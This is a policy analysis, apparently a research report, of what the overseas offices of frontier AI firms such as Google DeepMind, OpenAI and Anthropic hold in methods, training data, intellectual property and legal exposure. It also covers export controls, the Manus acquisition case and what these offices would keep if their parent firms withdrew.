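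The developer in this example has the latest methods. A team cut off from its firm would have only published methods and those it remembered or could work out for itself.

### Ideas in print

Of the 36 methods on Barnett's list, 22 came entirely from the United States and six from China. The rest came wholly or partly from Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Singapore. Meta built Llama 3 with a normalisation method from Edinburgh and a way of marking word positions from a Chinese company, without needing an office in Edinburgh or a partner in China. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods Barnett traced in V3, and he suspects even this overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

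The leading firms now publish less. The independent evaluator METR spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, with access to internal data. In the public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. An Anthropic researcher in an overseas office may know some of the redacted evidence that a professor in the same city does not.

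A firm loses its advantage from a research idea when it publishes the idea. In April 2024, Meta researchers in France and the United States described multi-token prediction, after experiments that would have taken one eight-chip server nearly four years. Eight months later, DeepSeek reported that it had used its own version to train V3 in China. If Meta had closed its Paris laboratory that summer, the method would have remained available in France, and DeepSeek could still have used it.

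## What data does a frontier firm depend on, and where are they kept?

Methods such as multi-token prediction need data to train on. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, which are short chunks of text, often only a few characters long, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At about four bytes per token, the data would take up about 130 terabytes and fit on five large hard disks. A 10-gigabit line could send it to another continent in 29 hours.

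Besides pretraining text, frontier firms train their models on simulated workplaces, the output of other models, their users' conversations and work they buy from experts. These kinds of data differ greatly in price and in how easily a rival could replace them.

### The public web

Companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union have to publish a summary of their training content on a form that should help copyright holders, among others, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model in the top size band for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. xAI's Grok 4.5 is also in the top bands, and Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that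 the bands group very different models together.

A million hours of video at a gigabyte an hour would fill 1,000 terabytes and take nine days to send on the same line. But OpenAI used its video partly as transcripts and captions, which take up almost no space.

OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, among their training data, and both run crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. OpenAI dates its crawled pages from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so the oldest presumably came from someone else's archive. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists licensed collections, physical texts, and material in less widely spoken languages such as Basque and Breton.

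A new developer could probably gather a similar collection of web pages in months. DeepSeek did, and judged that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading American models in reasoning. It also had fewer chips than their developers, so its choice of web pages can't account for much of the gap. The filtering is harder to copy, because firms rarely publish what their small trial runs showed about which pages to keep.

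### Paid experts and simulated workplaces

For post-training, firms need examples of good work and some way of scoring a model's attempts. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no equivalent test exists for a legal memo or an advertisement, so firms pay professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who took a job training an AI model through Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers. She joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A task took hours, and other workers checked it afterwards. Managers never told her whose model she was training, and they cancelled the project within days.

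Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Katya first saw an advertisement for $45 an hour, and lawyers can earn up to $400, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Those payments average about $520 a week per person over 26 weeks and 30,000 people, so most of them probably work part-time.

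The files are small, and a rival with enough money can commission its own. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to open an Asian office next year and is looking for clients among Chinese model developers. China also has its own suppliers, which *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, estimates are about half a year behind Silicon Valley. These suppliers charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of how a user did something, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of office work.

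Firms also increasingly want practice environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site in which the model can click and type. A task consists of an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for an Epoch AI newsletter, found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack about $300,000. SemiAnalysis says that environment companies hire overseas developers to build the cheaper copies, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

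Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If all of that went on tasks, it would buy 500,000 to 5 million. Exclusive rights to a task cost four or five times as much, because the seller can't then sell it to a competitor. Some firms now build environments in-house, partly to hide what they are training for.

Tasks stop being useful for training once a model gets good at them. The training algorithm compares good attempts with bad ones, so it learns nothing from a task the model always fails or always passes. Developers like to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A firm therefore has to keep buying harder tasks as its models improve. A rival with a weaker model could still learn a lot from the old tasks if it stole them. Scher includes good environments among the things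 a treaty might try to stop from spreading.

### Other models' output and users' conversations

OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised models, both its own and other firms'. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained one model to imitate them all. A firm can regenerate this kind of data if it still has the teacher models and enough chips to run them. An office that lost access to the parent's models would have to use weaker teachers, such as models with published weights.

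Conversations are harder to replace because a firm needs users to produce them. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. Anthropic uses the chats and coding sessions of people who permit this or who send feedback. It may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models, so a researcher in its London office could produce training data in the course of her ordinary work.

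A company without many users can try to buy another company's user data. An article in 虎嗅 describes the founder of a profitable Chinese app who asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was heading. The friend suggested giving up on products and selling the app's data.

### European rules on personal data

Most of this material has no legal tie to any country's territory, so a firm can copy it to storage beside the chips and train there. The main exception people think of is personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as anything someone could link to an identifiable person, such as a German dentist's name on a public web page. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, published draft guidelines confirming that the GDPR applies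 to scraping the web for generative AI.

The GDPR does not generally require a company to keep personal data in Europe. The company does need a legal reason for using them. Fortune (2024) found that the big AI developers mostly claimed a "legitimate interest" in training, the vaguest reason available. To send the data abroad, the company must rely on a European Commission decision that the destination country protects them adequately, or sign standard contract clauses with the recipient. Anthropic relies on both when it moves Europeans' personal data to its servers in the United States.

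A company that answers for the data remains in Europe. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is the "controller", the body legally responsible for deciding how personal data are used, for people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Under OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), an Irish subsidiary had that role for the same people, except those in Britain, who had to deal with a company in San Francisco. Europeans can ask Anthropic to delete or correct their data, but the company warns that correcting what a model says about them may be technically impossible.

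### What OpenAI promises to keep in a region

Data residency is a contractual promise about where data are kept. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, business and education customers can have their data stored in ten regions. In three of them, eligible customers can also have the model run locally. If a law firm asks ChatGPT to summarise a contract, the firm's location therefore affects whether OpenAI promises to store the contract locally and whether it also promises to run the model locally.

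| Step | Europe | Britain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the file, the chat and their backups | In region | In region | In region |
| Running the model on AI chips | In region for eligible customers | No promise | In region, GPT-5.2 only |
| Extracting the text from the PDF | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Handling logins, billing and workspace names | No promise | No promise | No promise |

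The third row matters most to a lawyer. OpenAI may convert the contract into plain text on ordinary processors in another country, even though the file is stored in Frankfurt and the model reads it there. If she switches on web search or connects another company's app, the data she sends to it falls under that company's terms. The promise doesn't cover test features, the web version of Codex and a few other products.

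According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers on its own platform can store data only in the United States, and can either pay 10% extra to have the model run there or let it run anywhere. Those who want storage in Europe have to rent Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. The terms can also change with a new model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it began keeping all traffic to them for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised no retention. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic does not train on this traffic.

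OpenAI doesn't normally train on business customers' data, so data residency contracts mostly cover conversations that never become training data. A student in Lyon with a personal account gets no such contract, though their chats may become training data.

### What an office abroad contributes

Staff in a Tokyo office can tell whether an answer sounds natural in Japanese, write grading instructions for local contractors, and meet publishers, which a team in California might struggle to do. None of this strictly requires a local office, though. Anthropic found Breton text without an office in Brittany. Katya's second job for Mercor was to rate conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. OpenAI signed a deal with the French newspaper Le Monde in March 2024, seven months before it announced that it would open an office in Paris.

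Data usually don't stay in the office that produced them. Once the Tokyo office has approved a batch of Japanese answers, the firm needs them wherever the training cluster is, and copying them costs almost nothing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in its summary where it keeps its training data, and the Commission's form has no question about it. The forms list the firms' Irish subsidiaries as the models' providers, but this doesn't show that any of the data are kept in Dublin.

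Data suppliers may keep more of the data than the firm's local office does. Unless the developer paid for exclusive rights, a local data company can sell the same tasks again, including to a domestic laboratory, and the people who wrote them can write more. Suppliers' copies are also vulnerable to theft. According to 虎嗅, hackers took four terabytes of data from the supplier Mercor, and Meta stopped working with the company.

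### Does data on its soil give a state leverage?

The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) counts data among the layers of AI in which Britain might find an advantage, and argues that overseas suppliers should not be the only ones to profit from National Health Service records and publicly funded research. Health records give Britain the most leverage. One public body holds them for most of the population and they are not on the web, so a foreign firm cannot get them without permission. Britain could refuse access, charge a high price, or demand something else in return.

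That bargaining power mostly ends when training does. As Anthropic explains, a finished model has no access to its training data. What it learned is in its weights, and deleting the records afterwards would not change the weights. Even a secure British data centre would not solve this, because the firm could train a model there and take the weights home, along with the benefit, without any patient's file leaving the country.

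Britain could keep more control by insisting that the new weights stay in the building. It could also let the model read a patient's record only when a doctor asks about that patient, so the service would stop as soon as Britain withdrew access. But either arrangement would give Britain leverage only over a medical product, and nothing OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed suggests that they needed British health records to reach the frontier.

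Ireland has already tried withholding data. In June 2024, at the request of the Irish data regulator, Meta paused its plan to train on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, before it began using the posts in May 2025. The regulator delayed Meta's use of the data by almost a year and won some changes, such as a better way to object, but it didn't stop the company from building models. A firm that trains on text from around the world can go without one region's for a while. Losing the text of a small language might be more noticeable, but only to the people who speak it.

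States have had more success by setting conditions for selling in their markets. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers that don't publish a summary of their training data, wherever the data are kept. A firm that trained entirely in Texas on American text would still have to publish one to sell in France. So far, firms have disclosed little. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 summaries and could not find another 46 that it thought the law required. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave the best marks to the small French developer Pleias.

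A regulator could in principle order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete the algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that European regulators might also order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. But Everalbum and its regulator were both American. If the Irish regulator ordered Anthropic's Dublin subsidiary to erase a model, it could fine the subsidiary for refusing, but the parent company in San Francisco would still control the weights.

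## Who owns the intellectual property, and which state can give orders about it?

When a researcher in a London office invents a training method, the law or her contract usually gives ownership to her employer at once. An agreement within the corporate group often passes ownership on to the American parent, which may share the rights with a subsidiary in another country. These transfers don't change who knows how to use the method.

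### From the researcher to the company

Under Britain's Patents Act of 1977, an employer owns an invention that an employee made in her normal duties, if someone in her job might reasonably be expected to invent things. The employer also owns the copyright in code and reports she writes at work. In the United States, the inventor initially owns the invention, so firms have new staff sign a contract that assigns their future inventions to the firm. In California, these contracts can't cover what an employee develops in her own time with her own equipment, unless it relates to the employer's business, as most of an AI researcher's ideas are likely to. German employers acquire an invention unless they release it within four months of the employee's report, but they owe the inventor reasonable payment.

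An employer can transfer the rights to an invention to its parent company for very little money. Ian Shanks worked for a British research subsidiary of Unilever in 1982, when he devised a sensor that manufacturers later used in glucose testers for diabetics. The subsidiary owned the invention and assigned its rights to the parent for £100. Unilever earned about £24 million from the patents, and in 2019 the Supreme Court awarded Shanks £2 million.

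Many multinationals use a standing agreement instead of separate transfers like this one. Under it, the parent pays the subsidiary's costs plus a margin and owns whatever the research produces.

### Who pays DeepMind, and for what

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the original British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still files accounts at Companies House, the public register. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, approved in July 2025, put its turnover at £1,325 million. Other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent, paid it this money for research and development.

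| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from other Alphabet companies | £1,527m | £1,325m |
| Administrative expenses | £1,391m | £1,114m |
| Staff and related costs, within those expenses | £826m | £1,012m |
| Fees as a margin over expenses | 10% | 19% |

Other Alphabet companies employ the company's researchers and charge it for them. These charges made up about nine-tenths of its expenses in 2024. The directors list the group's possible failure to attract and keep talent among the company's main risks. The directors do not identify the employers, so a reader cannot tell whether the researchers' contracts are with a British company or a foreign one.

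Expenses other than staff fell from about £564 million to £102 million in a year. The directors attribute the drop in total expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group, but do not say what the charges were for. Computing is one possibility. If so, Alphabet may have stopped passing part of the bill through London, and an outsider could not infer from the fall in turnover how much research the London teams did.

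The company owns almost nothing physical. At the end of 2024 its furniture and fittings were worth £176,000, and its computer equipment had a book value of zero. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating during the year, an average of about 845 kilowatts. Even if the offices had used none of that, it could have run only about 600 H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what Google DeepMind uses. DeepMind (2026) reported to a government register of payment practices that it paid suppliers about £15 million in the first half of 2026, so it was not buying a computing cluster then either.

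The accounts don't settle who owns the research. The only intangible asset on the balance sheet is £1.2 million of goodwill, but accounting rules generally treat a company's own research as a running cost, so even a very valuable method would not appear there. DeepMind's fees are better evidence, because it records them as payment for contract research, and the customer in such an arrangement normally owns the results. However, the agreements are not public and could leave some rights in London.

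Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) made its own agreement with Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) calls this company "Google DeepMind", and the company registered in London is not a party. Google offered British scientists priority access to its scientific AI tools, and the AI Security Institute priority technical access to its frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force.

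Demis Hassabis signed the memorandum for Google as DeepMind's chief executive. Less than a year later, Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) named Koray Kavukcuoglu as DeepMind's chief. A change of leadership doesn't end the memorandum, but a government without an enforceable contract depends heavily on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

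### Legal owners and the people who do the work

Tax authorities have long dealt with companies that own valuable rights and do very little. A group can lower its tax bill by placing its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having its other companies pay to use them. Most countries therefore require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would, a rule tax lawyers call the arm's-length principle.

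The OECD's guidance on applying this principle distinguishes legal ownership of an asset from the work of developing, enhancing, maintaining, protecting and exploiting it (DEMPE). A company that only holds the title is not entitled to keep the profits, which should go to the group companies that do and control the important work, use their own assets in it and bear the risks. A company that supplies money without controlling how the group uses it should earn no more than a financial return.

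Suppose a London subsidiary spends £100 million on research and charges its American parent £110 million. Britain taxes the £10 million margin. If the research then earns £2 billion, the parent's share of the profit is taxable in the United States. British tax inspectors could object if the important decisions were also made in London, for example if senior staff there chose which projects to fund or stop. Under the OECD's approach, some of the £2 billion should then count as the subsidiary's.

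DEMPE comes closer to measuring capability than legal title does, because inspectors have to find out who makes the decisions. Large groups already prepare files for this purpose that list their important intangible assets, the companies that legally own them and the main research agreements between affiliates. Tax authorities keep these files confidential. The files are also designed for dividing profit, so a highly skilled London team that follows a research plan set in California could count for little in them, even though its members could leave for a competitor next month.

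### Facebook's rights outside North America

A group can also split ownership by region. Under a cost-sharing agreement, two affiliates pay for research together, and each owns the results in its own territory. Facebook, now Meta, did this with its Irish subsidiary from September 2010, according to the U.S. Tax Court's opinion in *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The American company kept the rights to Facebook's technology in the United States and Canada. The Irish subsidiary got them for the rest of the world, where about 384 million of Facebook's 500 million monthly users lived.

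Facebook's Irish holding company had no employees, and its stated place of management was the Cayman Islands. The Irish operating company beneath it had nearly 200 staff. Facebook chose Dublin for its international headquarters partly for talent and nearby markets and partly to reduce its worldwide tax rate.

Facebook's Irish company had to pay the parent for the technology, user relationships and trademarks that already existed, in yearly instalments that depended on later results. It also had to pay a share of each year's development costs, based on its expected share of the benefits. Facebook put that share at 44% for 2010, while the US tax authority, the IRS, argued for 53.5%. In return, the Irish company owned the new technology in its territory, regardless of who had written the code.

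The dispute was mainly about what the existing technology and rights were worth. Facebook had valued them at $6.3 billion and the IRS at $19.9 billion. Judge Cary Pugh accepted the IRS's method but rejected several of its assumptions, which brought the value to $7.8 billion, according to Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins*. She also found that only the American company had contributed anything out of the ordinary at the outset. Neither side disputed that the Irish companies owned the rights.

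The Facebook case shows that a group can move the rights for most of the world into a company without staff. International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure* put the Irish subsidiary's payments to the parent at more than $14 billion from 2010 to 2016. In 2020 Facebook moved the international licences back to the United States. Neither transfer required its engineers to move. However, Facebook was a social network in 2010, and no public evidence shows that a frontier AI developer divides its model rights in the same way.

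### Why title says little about capability

Most of what makes a frontier model valuable is a trade secret. The law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Once a method is public, the owner can sue whoever leaked it, but competitors will still know it. Rivals can legally discover the same method through their own experiments. In general, they can also work it out from a product they bought, though the seller's contract may forbid this.

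In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, on condition that they not share them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but copies kept circulating. The leak did not change Meta's legal rights, but Meta had lost control of the weights.

A patent owner publishes the invention in return for up to 20 years of exclusive use. Patents apply country by country, so if a developer patented its best training recipe, rivals could use it in any country where the developer had no patent. Copyright covers the code that trains a model, but its coverage of the weights is doubtful, because American law requires a human author and a training algorithm sets the numbers. A firm therefore protects its weights mainly through secrecy and contracts, and in practice owns them because it has the file.

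A state that judged its AI capability by who owns the intellectual property could overestimate or underestimate it. It might host the legal owner of a famous model but nobody who could run it, as the Cayman Islands would if a firm copied Facebook's old structure. Or it might host several hundred people who could build the next model while the rights are owned elsewhere. Ownership still helps show who can license a model or sue over it, and which company a government has to deal with. Britain, for example, signed with Google LLC.

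### American rules that follow the item

US export law applies to an item largely regardless of who owns it. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover everything in the United States, as well as American-made goods, software and technology anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign products that contain controlled American parts or are made with controlled American technology.

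If an American firm copies a model from Texas to Frankfurt and its German subsidiary later sends the file to Singapore, the first transfer is an export and the second a re-export. American rules apply to the re-export even though the file moves between two foreign countries. If the firm had sold the European rights to an Irish affiliate between the two transfers, the file would still be American technology and need whatever licence applied.

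The deemed-export rule behind the June order on Anthropic's models has a counterpart for disclosures abroad. Even if a London office is allowed to receive a controlled design, letting an Indian colleague there read it can count as a re-export to India. The rules are looser for regular employees of companies that meet certain conditions.

Since 2016, Commerce has not counted sending or storing technology abroad as an export if the technology has strong end-to-end encryption, foreigners can't get the key, and it is not stored in countries such as Russia. Under this rule, a firm could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt. The exception probably would not cover inference there, because the server has to decrypt the weights to answer questions.

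An item can fall under the regulations and still need no licence for most destinations. Commerce first created a category for model weights in January 2025, in a rule the Biden administration issued in its last week. The rule covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some models trained outside the United States on advanced chips. It required a licence to send the weights abroad, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries.

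Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

When Commerce lifted its order on Anthropic's models at the end of June 2026, no general licence requirement for model weights had replaced the rule. An American firm could copy even its best weights to its own servers in Norway without government permission. It still needed permission to send them to embargoed countries or to companies on Commerce's restricted lists, and separate rules covered military users in China and Russia. Commerce can also add a licence requirement at any time by private letter, as it did in June. Just Security argues that such one-off letters may be the department's only option unless Washington considers broader safety rules.

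The old rule would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 anyway. They fell below its threshold, so the company could have sent them abroad without a licence. A compute threshold has to fall as methods improve, or it soon covers only the least efficient of the leading models.

The US government has ways other than export law to reach a model abroad. American courts can order a US company to hand over data it controls, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that this applies to a cloud provider's data on foreign servers. The government can also give orders to the parent company's directors.

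### What the host state can order

A host state can also give orders under its own laws. A British subsidiary is a British company, so British courts can order it to preserve documents, freeze its assets or close it. Employment law determines what a firm may demand of its London staff, and Parliament could ban a kind of research for anyone working in the country, regardless of employer. A court order against DeepMind Technologies Limited would reach a company that has some furniture and is owed a large sum by its affiliates. To stop the research, the government would have to direct its order at the researchers, their employers or the building.

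Britain can also block deals. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can also review the sale or licensing of assets, including ideas and techniques. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, even though no factory or laboratory would have changed hands.

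But the law applies only to deals since November 2020, which leaves out Google's purchase of DeepMind. It also suits a sale better than contract research, where the foreign parent may own each result as soon as researchers produce it. There may be no later transfer to review, so ministers would have to examine the research agreement itself.

Patents give a host state a more unusual power. A British government department can use a patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays compensation, even when the owner is in California. This power would help the government very little with a frontier model, because the firm has no reason to patent the parts that are hardest to copy.

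Orders from home and host states can conflict. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign firms making equipment under American licence. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies, including John Brown Engineering, from complying. John Brown was building turbines in Scotland to an American design. After it shipped them, Washington restricted the company's access to American goods. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, a local subsidiary of a Houston company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. President Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

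Sensor could obey the Dutch court because it had the equipment to deliver. An AI firm's German subsidiary may have only logins to a model on American servers. If a German court ordered it to keep the service running and the parent cancelled the logins, the subsidiary could not comply. The pipeline dispute would be a better guide if the weights were on a machine in Germany that local staff could operate.

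### Manus and the state it had left

China went further in 2026 and blocked the sale of Manus, an AI company that had already moved abroad. Manus makes an agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for its user. The agent relied on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, rather than a frontier model built by Manus. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, describes the move. Engineers at a Beijing company did the early work. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023, and in mid-2025 moved the headquarters and most of the China-based staff there.

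In December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press put the undisclosed price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, but China's commerce ministry said in January that it would assess the deal under its rules on technology exports, outbound investment and data, among others.

Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported on 27 April that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted that the one-line statement did not mention Meta. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thought this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules.

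The office gave no reasons, so lawyers have reconstructed the legal argument. Chambers starts with the phrase "Manus project", which the office used without mentioning any company's shares. Chinese law covers both direct and indirect foreign investment in China. The work had begun in China, with a Chinese team, and the founder still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. If the product, technology and team in Singapore were a continuation of that project, an American purchase of the Singapore company was indirectly a purchase of a Chinese project.

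This reading fits the facts, but it is one lawyer's inference, and the same lawyer approves of the decision as protection for China's AI industry. It also leaves companies unsure how few Chinese engineers, or how many years abroad, would put them outside China's jurisdiction. The law allows no appeal. The other rules that the commerce ministry listed may also have applied, but China has announced no finding under them. The case is therefore good evidence that China will review the sale of a firm that has left, but weaker evidence that the firm's move or its export of technology was illegal.

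Singapore did not defend its claim to Manus. In July a minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had not broken Singapore law by blocking Meta's deal with the company. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Chee added that a technology firm's home country decides whether it may relocate to Singapore. By the usual test of where a company is incorporated and run, Manus's home by then was Singapore. China instead based its claim on where the work and the people had come from, and Singapore accepted this.

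Meta complied with China's order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (CNA, 2026) reported that Manus had told users it would delete some of the data from its time under Meta, and that they could back it up and restore it.

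Meta and Manus had been together for about four months when the order came. Meta could return the shares and disconnect the systems, but neither government has a procedure for returning any useful knowledge Meta's engineers may have gained from the Manus team in that time.

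## What would an overseas office still have if the parent firm withdrew?

Meta gave up Manus because Beijing ordered it to. A parent firm can also choose to withdraw from an office, and what the office would still have depends mostly on the work people did there. Google DeepMind's London office existed before Google bought DeepMind, and it helps train Google's largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic have newer London offices that combine research with sales. OpenAI's Dublin office mainly helps customers use models built elsewhere.

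### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind recruits in ten places, from Bangalore to Zurich, and lists London first. Job adverts are some of the best public evidence of what people do there. Google's *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, offers the same job in London or Mountain View, California. The engineer would "respond to time-sensitive issues arising in large-scale training runs", improve the tools the pretraining teams share, and help researchers with the model's design and data. Google prefers candidates who can work with colleagues in other time zones, so the two sites probably work as one team.

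Google's advert doesn't show whether London already has engineers who can rescue training runs. It asks for only two years of programming experience and one of machine learning, so the new engineer would have to learn from someone who has rescued runs before, and that person could be in London or Mountain View. London also does some post-training. Flatnine, a site that collects public posts about companies, quotes a DeepMind recruiter looking for people to post-train Gemini agents in either city.

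Google doesn't publish the number of people in the London office. The accounts of its British company give no headcount, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reports estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 for DeepMind's British workforce. At that size, the £1,012 million in staff and related costs for 2024 would average between £500,000 and £1 million per person, which is believable in this field. Author lists don't help much either. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors but not their offices.

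DeepMind's London office has lost some authority over the work. In August 2026, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and hand its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would oversee both Gemini and frontier research and report to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and that three DeepMind engineers saw power moving there. A Google spokesperson denied this and said that much of the leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London. The engineers spoke anonymously, and may have exaggerated the shift if they were unhappy about the reshuffle. But even if most managers stay in London, the office could still have to request chips from California.

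### OpenAI and Anthropic in London

OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The office had roughly 200 staff by April 2026, when OpenAI leased a building in King's Cross with room for 544. The subsidiary sells OpenAI's products and does research, which it charges to the parent. Research accounted for £117.8 million of its £264.1 million in administrative expenses. If researchers cost about as much per person as other staff, around 50 of the 110 did research. There were fewer if, as seems likely, researchers earn more than sales staff.

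Share awards made up about two thirds of the £258 million that OpenAI spent on these employees. Any British successor to the office would have to persuade people to work without them.

Constantin reported in June 2026, in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, that Anthropic had taken London space that year for 800 people, about four times its headcount there, which suggests about 200 staff. Anthropic has advertised research, engineering and sales jobs in Europe but gives no breakdown of the London office, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 200 have worked on a large training run.

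People also move between these offices. Nolan reports that John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, London-based veterans of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, recently left for Anthropic. If they stay in London, Britain keeps their skills, although a different American company now directs their work.

### OpenAI in Dublin

OpenAI has more than 120 people in Ireland and plans to hire 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). The new jobs include sales, user support, privacy engineering and "forward deployed" engineering, which means working closely with customers to fit the model to their business. Engineers in the part of the office that OpenAI calls an applied AI lab will help customers build on existing models and won't do research on new ones.

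The office matters more for its legal role. In February 2024 the Irish data regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as the firm's single establishment in the European Union, which made the regulator the lead authority for OpenAI's handling of personal data. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI because the Italian regulator that imposed it had lost its authority over the case. OpenAI keeps this arrangement only if people in Ireland make real decisions about personal data.

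If OpenAI left Dublin, it would probably lose the protection of dealing with one lead regulator, and Ireland would lose several hundred jobs. Ireland would keep engineers who know how to make a model useful to a bank or a hospital, and they could do the same with another firm's model, but nobody in the jobs OpenAI has announced would know how to build a model.

### What the DeepMind office holds

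London DeepMind is the hardest of these cases, so the table covers it in full. There, "the office" means the London staff together with DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that charges for their research.

| Part | Possesses it | Has access to it | Owns it in law | Could rebuild it without Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unknown | Yes: Google recruits there for work on training runs | Probably not: DeepMind records its income as fees for research | Only with a new cluster, which Abecassis and colleagues price in billions |
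| Training cluster | No: DeepMind values its computer equipment at zero | Yes, judging by the work Google advertises | No, by DeepMind's balance sheet | Only with billions, by the same estimate from Abecassis and colleagues |
| Pretraining know-how | Some: Google recruits for it in London | Yes: Google expects staff to work across time zones | No: Tishler cites a ruling that workers may use their own knowledge | Unknown at frontier scale |
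| Research ideas | Yes: Barnett traces the Chinchilla rule partly to Britain | Unknown for ideas from Google's other offices | Probably not, by DeepMind's accounts | Many: Barnett found that about half of published methods needed less than one server |
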